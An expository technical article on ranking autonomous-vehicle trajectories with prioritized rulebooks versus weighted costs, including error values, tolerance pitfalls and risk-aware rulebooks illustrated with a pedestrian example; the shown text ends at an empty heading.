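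The split lets companies keep their own rules secret. If a manufacturer has only refined or augmented the public rulebook, any trajectory that is optimal under its own rulebook is also optimal under the public one. An investigator who finds that an available trajectory was strictly better under the public rules knows that the car did not follow them, without seeing the company's rulebook. Lercher and colleagues tested this kind of check on simulated ships and used public information to identify the vessels that broke the legal priorities in all the cases they tried. On a real road, it would be harder to establish which other trajectories the car could have taken.

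The boundary between public and private rules is less clear than the proposal suggests. Censi and colleagues observe that the lowest-priority rules tend to be specific to one company's equipment, but some equipment-specific rules concern safety. For example, a manufacturer may need to cap the car's speed when its computers are slow to interpret the scene. If the public rulebook includes a rule against holding up traffic, that rule overrides a cap ranked at the bottom, and the car drives too fast for its computers to interpret the scene safely. If the manufacturer ranks the cap higher, it may reverse public preferences. The regulator would have to reserve a place for such rules among the public ones, so it would need to know something about how each company's car works.

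## How a rulebook differs from a single weighted cost

Many planners rank trajectories by a scalar cost, a single number that the planner tries to minimize. This cost is usually a weighted sum of penalties. A rulebook may also contain weighted sums, since rule writers can merge rules of equal rank into one. But putting every rule into the same sum changes how the rules interact, which has both benefits and drawbacks.

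### A ranking for every pair

A scalar cost gives each trajectory a single number, so it ranks any two trajectories unless their costs are equal. It can't leave the order of a pair undecided for someone to settle later.

Equal costs can't represent incomparability either. In the obstacle example, staying in the lane and passing too close (*b*) is incomparable with both crossing the boundary (*c*) and crossing it by a longer path (*d*), while *c* is strictly better than *d*. If equal costs meant "incomparable" and *b* cost 5, then *c* and *d* would both have to cost 5, but *c* has to cost less than *d* because it is better.

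It takes several weighted sums to express a gap in the ranking. Suppose that clearance and lane keeping are the only two rules and that nobody has ranked them:

| Trajectory | Clearance violation | Lane violation | Cost with weights 1 and 1 | Cost with weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*: stays in lane | 0.5 m | 0 m | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *y*: crosses the line | 0 m | 0.4 m | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The two trajectories are incomparable because the two weightings rank them differently. With two unranked rules, one trajectory is at least as good as another exactly when it costs no more under every choice of non-negative weights. A planner with a single cost has to use one choice of weights. An engineer who sets both weights to 1 to be neutral still makes the car cross the line.

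### Trading safety for comfort

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on a minor rule outweighs a small loss on a major one. Take the cost

100 × clearance shortfall in meters + discomfort,

where discomfort is the earlier score for braking harder than a comfortable 1 m/s². A car that brakes at 4.5 m/s² and leaves a pedestrian enough room costs 12.25. A car that doesn't brake and passes 10 centimeters too close costs 10, so the planner chooses it. A rulebook that ranks clearance above comfort makes the first car better, however hard it brakes. As with clearance and path length earlier, a larger weight only reduces the shortfall at which this happens.

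The right weights also depend on how many rules there are. Suppose a certain clearance violation adds 10 to the cost and each comfort rule can add at most 3. Three comfort rules add at most 9, so they can't outweigh the violation. A fourth raises the maximum to 12, and the car may now pass too close for the sake of comfort, even though the clearance rule and its weight haven't changed. Engineers who add a rule to a weighted sum therefore have to check all the old weights again, whereas a new rule at the bottom of a rulebook can never reverse an existing preference.

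### Changing the scale of a rule

A rulebook uses only the order of each rule's scores, so squaring every score doesn't change how it ranks trajectories. Neither does applying any other strictly increasing function, meaning one that always gives larger outputs for larger inputs, because the scores stay in the same order. The function can differ from rule to rule.

A weighted sum has no such protection. Here both weights are 1:

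| Trajectory | Speeding | Time over the line | Sum | Sum with speeding squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 3 km/h | 1 s | 4 | 10 |
| *y* | 1 km/h | 4 s | 5 | 5 |

The weighted sum ranks trajectory *x* above *y*, but squaring the speeding score reverses that order. In a rulebook, *x* is better if lane keeping ranks above the speed limit, *y* is better if the speed limit ranks above lane keeping, and the two are incomparable if neither rule ranks above the other. Squaring the score changes none of these results.

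Adjusting the weights can undo some changes of scale but not all. If someone switches a score from meters to centimeters, dividing its weight by 100 restores the old cost. But no single weight can undo squaring the speeding score. In the plain sum, speeding by 1 km/h ties with spending 1 second over the line, and speeding by 2 km/h ties with spending 2 seconds there. After squaring, keeping the first tie requires a weight of 1 on speeding, and keeping the second requires a weight of ½.

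Rule writers who use a rulebook therefore only have to agree on which of two violations of a rule is worse, not on how much worse. This advantage disappears once a planner averages a score over several possible outcomes, because an average depends on the size of each score. Any function applied to the scores also has to be strictly increasing. Rounding is not strictly increasing because it can give different scores the same value, so it can change how a rulebook ranks trajectories.

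### Weights that reproduce a ranking

For a finite list of trajectories and a total order of rules, some weighted sum always gives the same ranking as the rulebook. Call the difference between the largest and smallest scores on a rule its range, and call the smallest non-zero difference between two scores its smallest gap. The weights are large enough if, for every rule on which the trajectories differ,

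weight × smallest gap > total of (weight × range) over all less important rules.

To see why, suppose that *x* is strictly better than *y*. On the most important rule where they differ, *x* scores lower by at least the smallest gap, which reduces its cost relative to *y* by at least the amount on the left. The less important rules can increase its relative cost by at most the amount on the right, so *x* has a lower total cost. If the two have the same score on every rule, their total costs are equal.

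Here is an example with three rules, travel time < clearance < no collisions, where the collision rule scores the speed at impact:

| Trajectory | Impact speed | Clearance shortfall | Travel time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0 m/s | 0 m | 60 s | 60 |
| *q* | 0 m/s | 0.2 m | 30 s | 80 |
| *u* | 0 m/s | 0.5 m | 20 s | 145 |
| *v* | 2 m/s | 0 m | 20 s | 220 |
| Smallest gap | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | |
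| Range | 2 | 0.5 | 40 | |

The weights come from working upward through the rules:

1. Travel time is the least important rule, so any positive weight will do. Let it be 1.
2. The weight on clearance times 0.2 must exceed 1 × 40, so it must be more than 200. Let it be 250.
3. The weight on collisions times 2 must exceed 250 × 0.5 + 1 × 40 = 165, so it must be more than 82.5. Let it be 100.

The costs in the last column then follow the rulebook's order: *p*, *q*, *u*, *v*. Collisions matter more than clearance but have a smaller weight, because the two rules use different units. Someone who reads only the weights could easily get the priorities wrong.

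The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A clearance weight of 160 violates it, but the costs are then 60, 62, 100 and 220, which is still the right order. The condition covers a worst case in which two trajectories differ by the smallest gap in clearance and the full range of travel times, and no pair on this list differs by both.

Weights that work for one list of trajectories may fail for another. Suppose the planner finds a fifth trajectory that passes 5 centimeters too close and takes 20 seconds. With a weight of 250 on clearance, its weighted cost is 12.5 + 20 = 32.5, the lowest on the list, while the rulebook ranks it second, behind *p*. The smallest gap in clearance is now 0.05 meters, so the condition requires a weight of more than 800. A planner that generates new candidates many times a second would have to keep recalculating its weights or set them using a minimum gap known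 in advance.

The weights also grow quickly with the number of rules. If every score is a whole number from 0 to 100, the smallest whole-number weights that meet the condition are 1, 101, 101² and so on. The scores then work like the digits of a number in base 101, with the most important rule's score as the leading digit. With 15 rules, about as many as nuTonomy reported, the largest weight is 101¹⁴, or roughly 10²⁸. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so when a trajectory breaks the top rule, rounding removes its scores on the least important rules from the total.

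### No cost function for continuous scores

If scores can take any value, the smallest gap may be zero, and the method for choosing weights fails. Sufficiently lopsided weights can still rank any particular pair of trajectories correctly. But as Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues point out in *Lexicographic Descent*, in general no single set of finite weights ranks every pair correctly.

A more complicated formula doesn't help, because no real-valued function represents the lexicographic order on the plane, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954. Banerjee (2018) gives the argument for a wider class of rankings in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*. In the case of two rules, let *s* be the score on the more important rule and *t* the score on the other. Suppose that every pair of non-negative numbers (*s*, *t*) can occur, and that some function *c* gives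 each pair a cost that agrees with the lexicographic order.

1. For every *s*, the pair (*s*, 0) is better than (*s*, 1), so *c*(*s*, 0) < *c*(*s*, 1). These two costs mark the ends of an interval on the number line, and the interval has some length, however short.
2. If *s* is smaller than *s*′, then (*s*, 1) is better than (*s*′, 0), so *c*(*s*, 1) < *c*(*s*′, 0). The interval for *s* ends before the interval for *s*′ begins, so no two intervals overlap.
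3. Every interval contains a fraction, a ratio of two whole numbers. Since the intervals don't overlap, each value of *s* gets a different fraction.
4. Fractions can be put in a numbered list, and the real numbers can't. There are too many values of *s* for each to have its own fraction, so *c* cannot exist.

Nothing in the argument assumes that *c* is a weighted sum, or even that it is continuous. What it does need, as Banerjee's more general conditions bring out, is an uncountable number of levels on the first criterion at which the second can still make a difference. If the more important score takes only whole values, the argument fails, and a suitable cost is easy to find:

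*s* + *t*/(1 + *t*).

The fraction is always less than 1, so it can never outweigh an increase of 1 in *s*. A trajectory with *s* = 0 and *t* = 1,000,000 costs just under 1, while one with *s* = 1 and *t* = 0 costs exactly 1.

Debreu's result doesn't strictly apply to software, because a computer can store only finitely many different numbers. Huge weights could in principle reproduce the ranking of all of them, but the gaps between neighboring numbers are so small that the computer couldn't add up the resulting costs accurately. The result matters more for the specification, because a regulator who wants strict priorities between continuous scores can't express them as an equivalent formula for a single cost.

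### The error value

Yes/no scores avoid all these difficulties, because their gaps and ranges are both 1. Chang and colleagues use such scores in their ScenicRules benchmark, which grades drives by an "error value". Each broken rule adds 2ᵐ to the error value, where *m* is the number of rules that rank below it.

The measure comes from an earlier paper by Chang, Xu and colleagues, *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS*. CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software. The researchers were building an automatic search for simulated situations in which these systems fail, and needed a number to steer it toward worse failures. An earlier search method kept information only about the worst failure so far.

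If four rules form a total order, their weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking the second rule costs 4, which is more than the 3 for breaking both rules below it. This works at every level because

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵐ⁻¹ = 2ᵐ − 1,

so breaking one rule always costs more than breaking all the rules below it. In an example with five rules, Chang, Xu and colleagues compare a drive that breaks the four lesser rules with one that breaks only the top rule. The error values are 15 and 16.

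The measure preserves the priorities even when the rules don't form a single ranked list. If *x* is strictly better than *y* on yes/no scores, each rule that only *x* breaks lies below some rule that only *y* breaks. For any rule that only *y* breaks, with *m* rules below it, those *m* rules can be listed so that each comes after the ones it outranks. Their weights in that order are at most 1, 2, 4 and so on, so they total at most 2ᵐ − 1, which is less than the weight of the rule above them. Summing over all the rules that only *y* breaks shows that the rules only *x* breaks have a smaller total weight, so *y* has the higher error value.

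With anything finer than yes/no scores, the error value can contradict the rulebook. Take two rules, lane keeping < no collisions, with weights of 1 and 2:

| Trajectory | Impact speed | Crosses the line | Error value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 m/s | yes | 3 |
| *y* | 15 m/s | no | 2 |

A rulebook that scores collisions by impact speed ranks *x* above *y*, but *y* has the lower error value because the error value counts a crash at 15 m/s the same as one at 1 m/s. Chang, Xu and colleagues state as a proposition that a drive the rulebook ranks worse has a higher error value. The proposition is false in general because their rulebook takes severity into account, and it holds only for yes/no verdicts. They acknowledge later that the error value depends only on which rules a drive breaks, and they report average violation scores separately.

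The error value also fills in priorities that nobody has set. Recall the five-rule example:

gentle steering ⇄ gentle braking → lane keeping → no collision ← obstacle clearance

Four rules rank below no collision, so its weight is 2^4 = 16. Two rank below lane keeping, so its weight is 4, and none rank below obstacle clearance, so its weight is 1. Leaving the lane counts as four times as bad as passing too close, although the rulebook doesn't rank these two rules against each other. The ratio depends on how many minor rules someone happened to write. Adding a third comfort rule below lane keeping would raise it from four to eight.

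Averaging error values across drives can also override the rules' priorities. Chang and colleagues divide each error value by the largest possible one and report the average over many simulated drives. With four rules in a line, the largest value is 15. A driving system that breaks only the top rule, in one drive out of ten, averages 8/150, or about 0.053. A system that breaks only the bottom rule, but in all ten drives, averages 10/150, or about 0.067. If the top rule forbids hitting pedestrians and the bottom one concerns comfort, the system that hits a pedestrian gets the better average. The error value preserves the priorities within a single drive, but in the average, minor violations in many drives can outweigh a serious one, as with any weighted cost.

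### When the top rule silences the rest

The main objection to strict priorities is that they give tiny differences too much influence. If a score can take any value in a range, two trajectories almost never tie. The top rule then decides nearly every comparison, and the rules below it have almost no effect.

Suppose that a car has to pass a parked van and can't leave the required 1.5 meters. One trajectory is smooth and leaves a gap of 1.04 meters. Another leaves 1.041 meters but requires braking at 6 m/s². If clearance ranks above comfort, the second is better, so the car brakes hard to gain a millimeter. The car's sensors are unlikely to measure the gap that precisely, so the choice may depend on noise. A moment later, the smooth trajectory may appear to leave a millimeter more, and the car would stop braking.

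A defender of strict priorities can reply that the fault lies in the score, because nobody believes that a millimeter of clearance matters. That seems right to a large extent, but it leaves rule writers with the task of deciding which differences are too small to count. Several methods are available, and three trajectories are enough to compare them:

| Trajectory | Safety violation | Discomfort |
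|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | 2 |
| *y* | 0.8 | 1 |
| *z* | 1.6 | 0 |

Safety ranks above comfort, so the exact order is *x*, *y*, *z*.

### Acceptable ranges and bins

One remedy is to give a score of zero to everything within an acceptable range, as the clearance rule of Censi and colleagues does. Wongpiromsarn does the same with the risk of breaking a rule, and explains that a threshold prevents "over-optimization of higher-priority rules" and so lets lower-priority rules affect the ranking. If safety violations of up to 1 are acceptable, and only the excess counts, the three safety scores become 0, 0 and 0.6. Trajectories *x* and *y* now tie on safety, so they are ranked by comfort, and the order is *y*, *x*, *z*.

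This works well as long as the car can stay within the range. But both trajectories past the parked van fall short of 1.5 meters, so the extra millimeter still determines which one ranks higher. Letting even a tiny improvement outweigh all lower-priority rules makes much less sense for the gap between a car and a parked van than for a certain collision with a pedestrian, where every reduction in speed is worth having, whatever it does to the passengers' comfort.

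Fixed bins also work outside the acceptable range. The rule writer divides the scale into bins, and all scores in the same bin count as equal. With 10-centimeter bins, the two trajectories past the van fall in the same bin, with shortfalls of 46 and 45.9 centimeters, so the smooth one is better. As with the rounded clearance scores earlier, this can't create cycles.

A difference of one millimeter can still decide the ranking at the edge of a bin, because shortfalls of 50 and 49.9 centimeters fall in different bins. This will be rare. If the shortfalls are spread evenly, an edge falls between two scores a millimeter apart only about once in a hundred times. But the position of the edges can also determine which trajectory ranks best. If the rule writer rounds the safety scores of *x*, *y* and *z* down to whole numbers, they become 0, 0 and 1, and *y* is best. Rounding to the nearest whole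 number gives 0, 1 and 2, and *x* is best.

Neither method is a refinement of the original rulebook, since both can reverse a strict preference, as they do for *x* and *y*. They also discard information. Two trajectories with safety scores of 0.1 and 0.9 tie on safety if the rule writer rounds down, and if they are equally comfortable, they tie altogether. The rule writer can prevent this by adding the exact safety score as another rule at the bottom:

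exact safety score < discomfort < binned safety score.

Small differences in safety then still count, but only when nothing else separates the trajectories.

### Why tolerances fail

With bins, two nearby scores can count as different just because an edge lies between them. Treating any two scores as equal if they differ by less than some tolerance would avoid this, but it can produce a cycle, as the earlier example with clearance and travel time showed. With a tolerance of 1, the three trajectories here also form a cycle, since *y* beats *x* and *z* beats *y* on comfort, but *x* beats *z* on safety.

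This happens because "equal within a tolerance" isn't transitive. Two differences that are each within the tolerance can add up to one that exceeds it.

A planner might go through a list of options, always keeping the better of its current choice and the next candidate. If the order is *x*, *y*, *z*, it ends with *z*. If the order is *y*, *z*, *x*, it ends with *x*, and if it is *z*, *x*, *y*, it ends with *y*. The car's behavior then depends on the order in which the software happens to list the options.

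Measuring the tolerance from the best available score solves this problem but creates another. The planner keeps every trajectory whose safety score is within 1 of the lowest, and chooses the most comfortable of those. The lowest score is 0, so it keeps *x* and *y* and chooses *y*. If another vehicle then blocks *x*, the lowest available score rises to 0.8, *z* comes within the tolerance, and the planner chooses *z*. The car has switched from *y* to a less safe trajectory because it lost an option it wasn't going to take. No fixed ranking of the three trajectories can produce both choices, so an investigator could not explain them by pointing to a ranking.

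A tolerance is harmless when there are only two candidates, since a cycle needs at least three. Penlington and colleagues use one to compare the results of two planning methods, ignoring differences of up to 0.001 on each rule. The methods tied in 117 of 150 recorded traffic scenes. For choosing among many trajectories, acceptable ranges and bins are safer. They work well together, with a range defining what counts as compliance and bins grouping the violations beyond it.

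### What a weighted cost does better

A weighted cost doesn't need these repairs. With a weight of 100 on clearance in meters, losing a millimeter adds 0.1 to the cost, and any noticeable gain in comfort outweighs it. The cost changes in proportion to the clearance, so there are no thresholds where the car's behavior suddenly changes for no good reason.

Safety also has to be weighed against other goals, because all driving involves some risk. If the top rule scored the probability of injuring someone, with no acceptable range, the best decision would usually be not to set off. Drivers accept a small risk to get somewhere. A weighted cost can represent that trade-off directly, and its designers must put a number on it. A rulebook can represent it only by setting an acceptable range or by merging the rules involved.

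A single cost is also easier to optimize. The usual way to apply strict priorities is to find the best score on the top rule, hold it fixed, and then move to the next rule. Penlington and colleagues note that this method optimizes each rule without regard to those below it, which makes it prone to poor solutions. A weighted sum includes all the rules from the start. Smooth penalties with moderate weights also suit standard optimization software, which uses the slope of the cost to improve a trajectory.

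Finally, one number per drive makes it simple to compare driving systems over thousands of drives. According to Chang and colleagues, the benchmarks nuPlan, NAVSIM and CommonRoad combine weighted objectives such as collision avoidance, clearance, progress and comfort into a single cost. The public competitions based on NAVSIM and on the CARLA simulator also combine their metrics into one score. A competition has to rank its entrants, and a rulebook doesn't do that by itself, because one system may be better in some scenarios, another better in others, and the two incomparable in the rest.

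Chang and colleagues object that such weights express relative importance to some extent but don't capture explicit priorities. This criticism is fair when the weights let comfort and progress make up for a collision. But large enough weights do capture strict priorities when scores come in fixed steps, and the error value in Chang and colleagues' own benchmark is a weighted sum of this kind.

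## Ranking plans when other road users are unpredictable

The original rulebook ranks realizations, which include the movements of everyone around the car. A planner has to choose a plan, meaning the car's intended trajectory, before those movements happen, and its choice may affect them. For example, a pedestrian at the curb may step into the road because the car slows down. Wongpiromsarn describes the original method as limited to judging behavior after the fact, and in March 2026 introduced risk-aware rulebooks, an extension that ranks plans in advance.

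If other road users' responses were known in advance, the planner could compute the realization that each plan leads to and rank the plans with the original rulebook. But different responses usually give different rankings, and the car can carry out only one plan.

### Scenarios and reactions

Risk-aware rulebooks represent the uncertainty as a set of scenarios, each with a probability. A scenario specifies what nearby people are like, such as how attentive or aggressive they are, and a reaction model gives their movements for any plan. For example, one scenario might contain a pedestrian who crosses only if the car slows. The car's plan affects whether this pedestrian crosses, but not the probability that such a pedestrian is there.

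Many planners ignore such reactions. They predict what everyone else will do and then plan around the prediction. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) points out that this amounts to assuming nobody will respond to the car. A car waiting to merge into dense traffic then plans as if no one will make room, so it drives too cautiously and in the extreme case never moves, which roboticists call the frozen-robot problem. More accurate predictions don't solve this, because they still don't depend on the car's plan. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) posed the question a planner needs answered: "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Five years later, *INTERACT* found that most prediction models still relied only on past events.

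### Four measures of risk

Because the outcome is uncertain, each rule gives a plan a range of possible scores, each with a probability. A risk measure combines these scores and probabilities into one number.

Suppose a car plans to overtake a cyclist who may wobble. The clearance shortfall will be zero with a probability of 90%, 20 cm with a probability of 8% and 100 cm with a probability of 2%. Let *f* stand for the uncertain score, and let the level α be 0.95 where a measure needs one:

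| Risk measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | E[*f*] = sum of probability × score | 3.6 cm |
| Worst case | largest score with a non-zero probability | 100 cm |
| Value at risk (VaR) | smallest *d* for which Pr(*f* ≤ *d*) ≥ α | 20 cm |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | smallest value, over all *b*, of *b* + E[max(*f* − *b*, 0)] / (1 − α) | 52 cm |

Expected value is the average over all outcomes. Value at risk is the score that the plan will stay at or below with a probability of at least 95%. Conditional value at risk is the average over the worst 5% of outcomes. Here those consist of the 2% at 100 cm and another 3% at 20 cm, so the average is

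(2 × 100 + 3 × 20) / 5 = 52 cm.

The formula in the table gives the same result when *b* is 20. Some authors label the levels the other way round, so that 0.05 means the worst 5%.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, criticize the two simplest measures, the average and the worst case. Knowing that a car doesn't crash on average would reassure few passengers, and a car that must avoid every possible crash "would never leave the garage." Value at risk lies between these extremes, but it doesn't reflect how bad the worst outcomes are. If the cyclist's worst wobble left a shortfall of 300 cm instead of 100, value at risk would still be 20 cm, but conditional value at risk would rise to 132 cm. Banking regulators had a similar concern, and Majumdar and Pavone note that in 2014 the Basel Committee replaced value at risk with conditional value at risk in its guidelines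 on market risk.

Majumdar and Pavone propose six conditions for a sensible risk measure. Wongpiromsarn requires only monotonicity, which means that if one plan's score is never higher than another's in any scenario, its risk must not be higher. All four measures satisfy this, but some plausible ones don't, such as the average plus three standard deviations. That measure gives a risk of 10 to a plan certain to score 10 and a risk of 5 + 3 × 5 = 20 to a plan with even chances of 0 and 10, although the second plan's score is never higher.

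Value at risk fails another of the six conditions, that the risk of two costs together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks. This matters when people split or merge rules. Suppose a plan has a 0.6% chance of hitting a pedestrian and a 0.6% chance of hitting a cyclist, and can't hit both. At a level of 0.99, value at risk is zero for each collision rule, because each chance is below 1%. A single rule covering both collisions has a 1.2% chance of a violation, so its value at risk is above zero. A designer who uses this measure and writes a separate rule for every road user may therefore accept far more total risk than the value at risk for any one rule indicates.

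### Counting only the excess

Each rule also gets a threshold, the largest risk that counts as acceptable. For a plan *p*, the new score on a rule *r* is

max(risk of *p* under *r* − threshold of *r*, 0).

With a threshold of 10 cm, the plan to overtake the cyclist scores 0 under expected value, 10 under value at risk, 42 under conditional value at risk and 90 under the worst case. As with the acceptable ranges described earlier, every risk up to the threshold counts as equally good. A designer can choose different measures and thresholds for different rules, for example conditional value at risk for collisions and expected value for travel time.

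The result is still a rulebook, but it ranks plans instead of realizations. Each new rule gives every plan a nonnegative number, there are still finitely many rules, and their priorities are unchanged. The original proof that preferences are consistent relies only on these properties, so there are no preference cycles among plans. The operations for refining rulebooks also still apply.

When merging rules, however, it matters whether the designer combines the scores before or after measuring their risk. In the example with the pedestrian and the cyclist, each rule had a risk of zero, but the combined rule did not. A merger that was a valid refinement for known outcomes may therefore change existing preferences between plans when outcomes are uncertain.

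### Safe plans and trade-offs

Wongpiromsarn calls a plan safe if it scores zero on every risk-aware rule, which means that no risk exceeds its threshold. Three results follow:

- Every safe plan is optimal, because no plan can score below zero on any rule.
- Any plan that is at least as good as a safe plan is also safe.
- If at least one safe plan is available, the optimal plans are exactly the safe ones. An unsafe plan scores worse than a safe one on some rule and better on none.

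All safe plans therefore tie, and a designer who cares which one the car chooses has to add another rule with the lowest priority or lower a threshold. "Safe" here covers every rule, including those about comfort, so discomfort alone can make a plan unsafe. A plan may also count as safe even though it carries an accepted chance of killing someone.

When no plan is safe, an optimal plan still has a useful property. Suppose an alternative scores better than the optimal plan on some rule *r*. Then there must be a rule *s*, not less important than *r*, on which the alternative has some chance of doing worse. The proof has three steps:

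1. Suppose that the alternative scored no worse on any rule except those below *r*. Its advantage on *r* would offset all of those, so it would be strictly better than the optimal plan, which is impossible. So there is a rule *s*, not below *r*, on which the optimal plan has the lower score.
2. A lower score after subtracting the threshold means a lower risk, so the optimal plan also has the lower risk under *s*.
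3. If the alternative had no chance of doing worse on *s*, monotonicity would make its risk no higher than the optimal plan's. This contradicts step 2.

Wongpiromsarn presents this property as a basis for explaining decisions, since an engineer can always name a rule that justifies rejecting the alternative. The property does rule out choices that sacrifice something without gaining anything. But the alternative may have only a one-in-a-billion chance of doing worse on the named rule, and the difference may be tiny, so the car can have a reason under its rulebook that is still a poor one.

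A stronger version compares plans within individual scenarios. If an alternative does better than the optimal plan on a rule in some scenarios, then either those scenarios have a total probability of zero, the optimal plan's risk on that rule is already acceptable, or the alternative has some chance of doing worse on a rule that is not less important. This version requires the risk measure to fall whenever a plan improves in some scenarios with a non-zero probability and gets worse in none. Of the four measures above, only expected value meets that condition. If risk is measured by the worst case, for example, two plans to overtake the cyclist tie when both might leave 100 cm too little room, even if one usually leaves plenty and the other usually doesn't. The car could then choose the plan that is usually worse, with no advantage to make up for it.

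### Pedestrians on the sidewalk

Wongpiromsarn illustrates the method with a car driving at 15 m/s toward a group of pedestrians on the sidewalk, 25 meters ahead. The car has four plans:

- keep its speed and stay in the center of its lane
- slow gently, at 1 m/s²
- brake hard, at 4.5 m/s², and stop just in time
- keep its speed but shift 1 meter sideways, which leaves enough room even if someone steps out

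In the four scenarios, the pedestrians respond as follows:

| Scenario | Probability | Keep speed | Slow gently | Brake hard | Shift sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the road | 98% | – | – | – | – |
| Someone enters whatever the car does | 0.1% | enters | enters | enters | enters |
| Someone enters if the car slows at all | 0.9% | – | enters | enters | – |
| Someone enters if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s² | 1% | – | – | enters | – |
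| **Total chance that someone enters** | | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 0.1% |

The second scenario covers accidents and inattention, such as a child running into the road or someone tripping. In the last two scenarios, people who want to cross take the car's slowing as a sign that it is giving way.

The rulebook has four rules. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians ranks highest, followed by lane keeping. Traffic flow and comfort rank below both and are incomparable with each other. As described earlier, the collision rule uses the square of the impact speed, and the comfort rule uses the square of the excess braking. The traffic flow rule subtracts the car's lowest speed from the speed limit.

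| Rule | Keep speed | Slow gently | Brake hard | Shift sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, if someone enters | 225 | 175 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Traffic flow | 0 | 1.77 | 15 | 0 |
| Comfort | 0 | 0 | 12.25 | 0 |

Only the collision score depends on what the pedestrians do. Its expected values are:

- Keep speed: 0.001 × 225 = 0.225
- Slow gently: 0.010 × 175 = 1.75
- Brake hard: 0.020 × 0 = 0
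- Shift sideways: 0.001 × 0 = 0

Slowing gently makes a collision about a fifth less severe but ten times as likely, so its expected harm is nearly eight times that of keeping speed. A planner that ignored people's reactions to the car would use the same 0.1% chance of collision for both plans. It would calculate an expected harm of 0.175 for slowing gently and wrongly rank it above keeping speed. Braking hard draws even more people into the road, but it does no harm in this example because the car stops before reaching them.

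The conclusion depends heavily on the 0.9% of cases in which slight slowing invites someone to cross. Slowing slightly has the lower expected harm only if that figure is below about 0.03%. The probabilities are invented for illustration, but the effect is plausible. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which people stood at a roadside while an automated car slowed, sometimes for them and sometimes for a red light farther on. When the car was slowing for the traffic light and showed no light signal of its own, the 29 people included in the analysis crossed in front of it in 57% of trials.

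That figure overstates the effect of slowing. The researchers asked participants to cross if they felt comfortable, and most who crossed set off while the car was still more than 39 meters away, around when the gap in traffic opened. Participants crossed with the car between 6 and 39 meters away in 11% of trials when it was slowing for the light, compared with 21% when it was stopping for them, so they could partly tell the difference. The experiment also had no trials in which the second car kept its speed, so it can't show how many extra crossings the slowing caused.

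### Which plan wins

The best plan depends on the risk measure and threshold for collisions, and on the threshold for lane keeping. The following results assume thresholds of zero for traffic flow and comfort:

| Measure for collisions | Collision threshold | Best if the lane threshold is below 1 m | Best if it is 1 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | below 0.225 | brake hard | shift sideways |
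| Expected value | 0.225 or more | keep speed | keep speed or shift (tie) |
| VaR, level up to 0.999 | any | keep speed | keep speed or shift (tie) |
| CVaR, level 0.99 | below 22.5 | brake hard | shift sideways |
| CVaR, level 0.99 | 22.5 or more | keep speed | keep speed or shift (tie) |
| Worst case, or VaR or CVaR above 0.999 | below 175 | brake hard | shift sideways |
| Worst case, or VaR or CVaR above 0.999 | from 175 to just under 225 | slow gently | shift sideways |
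| Worst case, or VaR or CVaR above 0.999 | 225 or more | keep speed | keep speed or shift (tie) |

Value at risk with a threshold of zero limits the probability of a collision. At a level of 0.999, the limit is 0.1%, which is exactly the probability of a collision if the car keeps its speed. Keeping speed therefore satisfies the collision rule, and because it breaks no other rule, it is optimal. At any higher level, it breaks the collision rule, and braking hard or shifting sideways is optimal instead.

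Slowing gently is the hardest plan to justify, though many drivers would probably regard it as the considerate choice. It can never rank first under expected value. Under the worst case, it ranks first only if the collision threshold is at least 175, equivalent to hitting a pedestrian at 13.2 m/s, or about 48 km/h. That impact would have to be acceptable under the specification, while one at 54 km/h would not. The lane threshold must also be below 1 meter, a condition Wongpiromsarn doesn't mention, because otherwise shifting sideways breaks no rule and ranks first. Wongpiromsarn notes that conditional value at risk can favor slowing gently at levels above about 0.9987, but there too the collision threshold must be at least 175, or braking hard ranks higher.

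The example leaves out some hazards that would affect the choice. Wongpiromsarn based it on a crash in Romania, where a Tesla hit an oncoming car when it steered around someone who had fallen in front of it. In the example, however, shifting sideways never leads to a collision with oncoming traffic, and no vehicle is behind the car when it brakes hard.

The priorities are the same in every row of the table, yet each of the four plans ranks first in at least one row. If the regulator supplies only the rulebook and leaves the measures and thresholds to the designer, as Wongpiromsarn suggests, the designer can choose any of the four plans. A regulator who wants to control how much danger the car poses to pedestrians must also set the measure and threshold for collisions.

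Uncertainty also makes it harder to check a manufacturer's compliance. If a child runs out after the car has chosen to keep its speed, an investigator can show that braking hard would have been strictly better. That would prove the car had not followed the rulebook if the outcome had been certain when it chose. Because the outcome was uncertain, the car may have followed the rulebook, and to check, the investigator would need to know which probabilities, measures and thresholds the planner used at the time.

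### Estimating the probabilities

The original rulebook needed no probabilities, and the new results can be very sensitive to them. With value at risk at a level of 0.999 and a threshold of zero, keeping speed ranks first if the chance of an erratic pedestrian is 0.1%. If the chance is 0.11%, the value at risk of keeping speed jumps from 0 to 225, and braking hard ranks first. Measuring such a small difference would take roughly 400,000 observed encounters like this one. Expected value changes more gradually, from 0.225 to 0.2475, but a threshold between those two would also reverse the choice.

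In a later paper, Wongpiromsarn applied risk-aware rulebooks to a simulated car merging between two others on a highway. The simulation also used assumed probabilities, with a 45% chance that the driver behind would respond promptly, 25% late, 20% weakly and 10% not at all. The planner evaluated every plan on the same 200 random scenarios. That may be enough for common behavior, but an event with a probability of 0.1%, such as the erratic pedestrian, has an 82% chance of never appearing in the sample. Even the worst-case measure would then miss the danger. Wongpiromsarn acknowledges that the method's guarantees don't yet account for errors in estimating risk from a finite sample.

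A risk threshold for each plan also doesn't limit the total risk over many plans. If a car passed ten such groups of pedestrians a day and accepted a 0.1% chance of a collision each time, it would hit someone about once every 100 days. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to consider how often the whole fleet will face such choices.

### Predicting reactions

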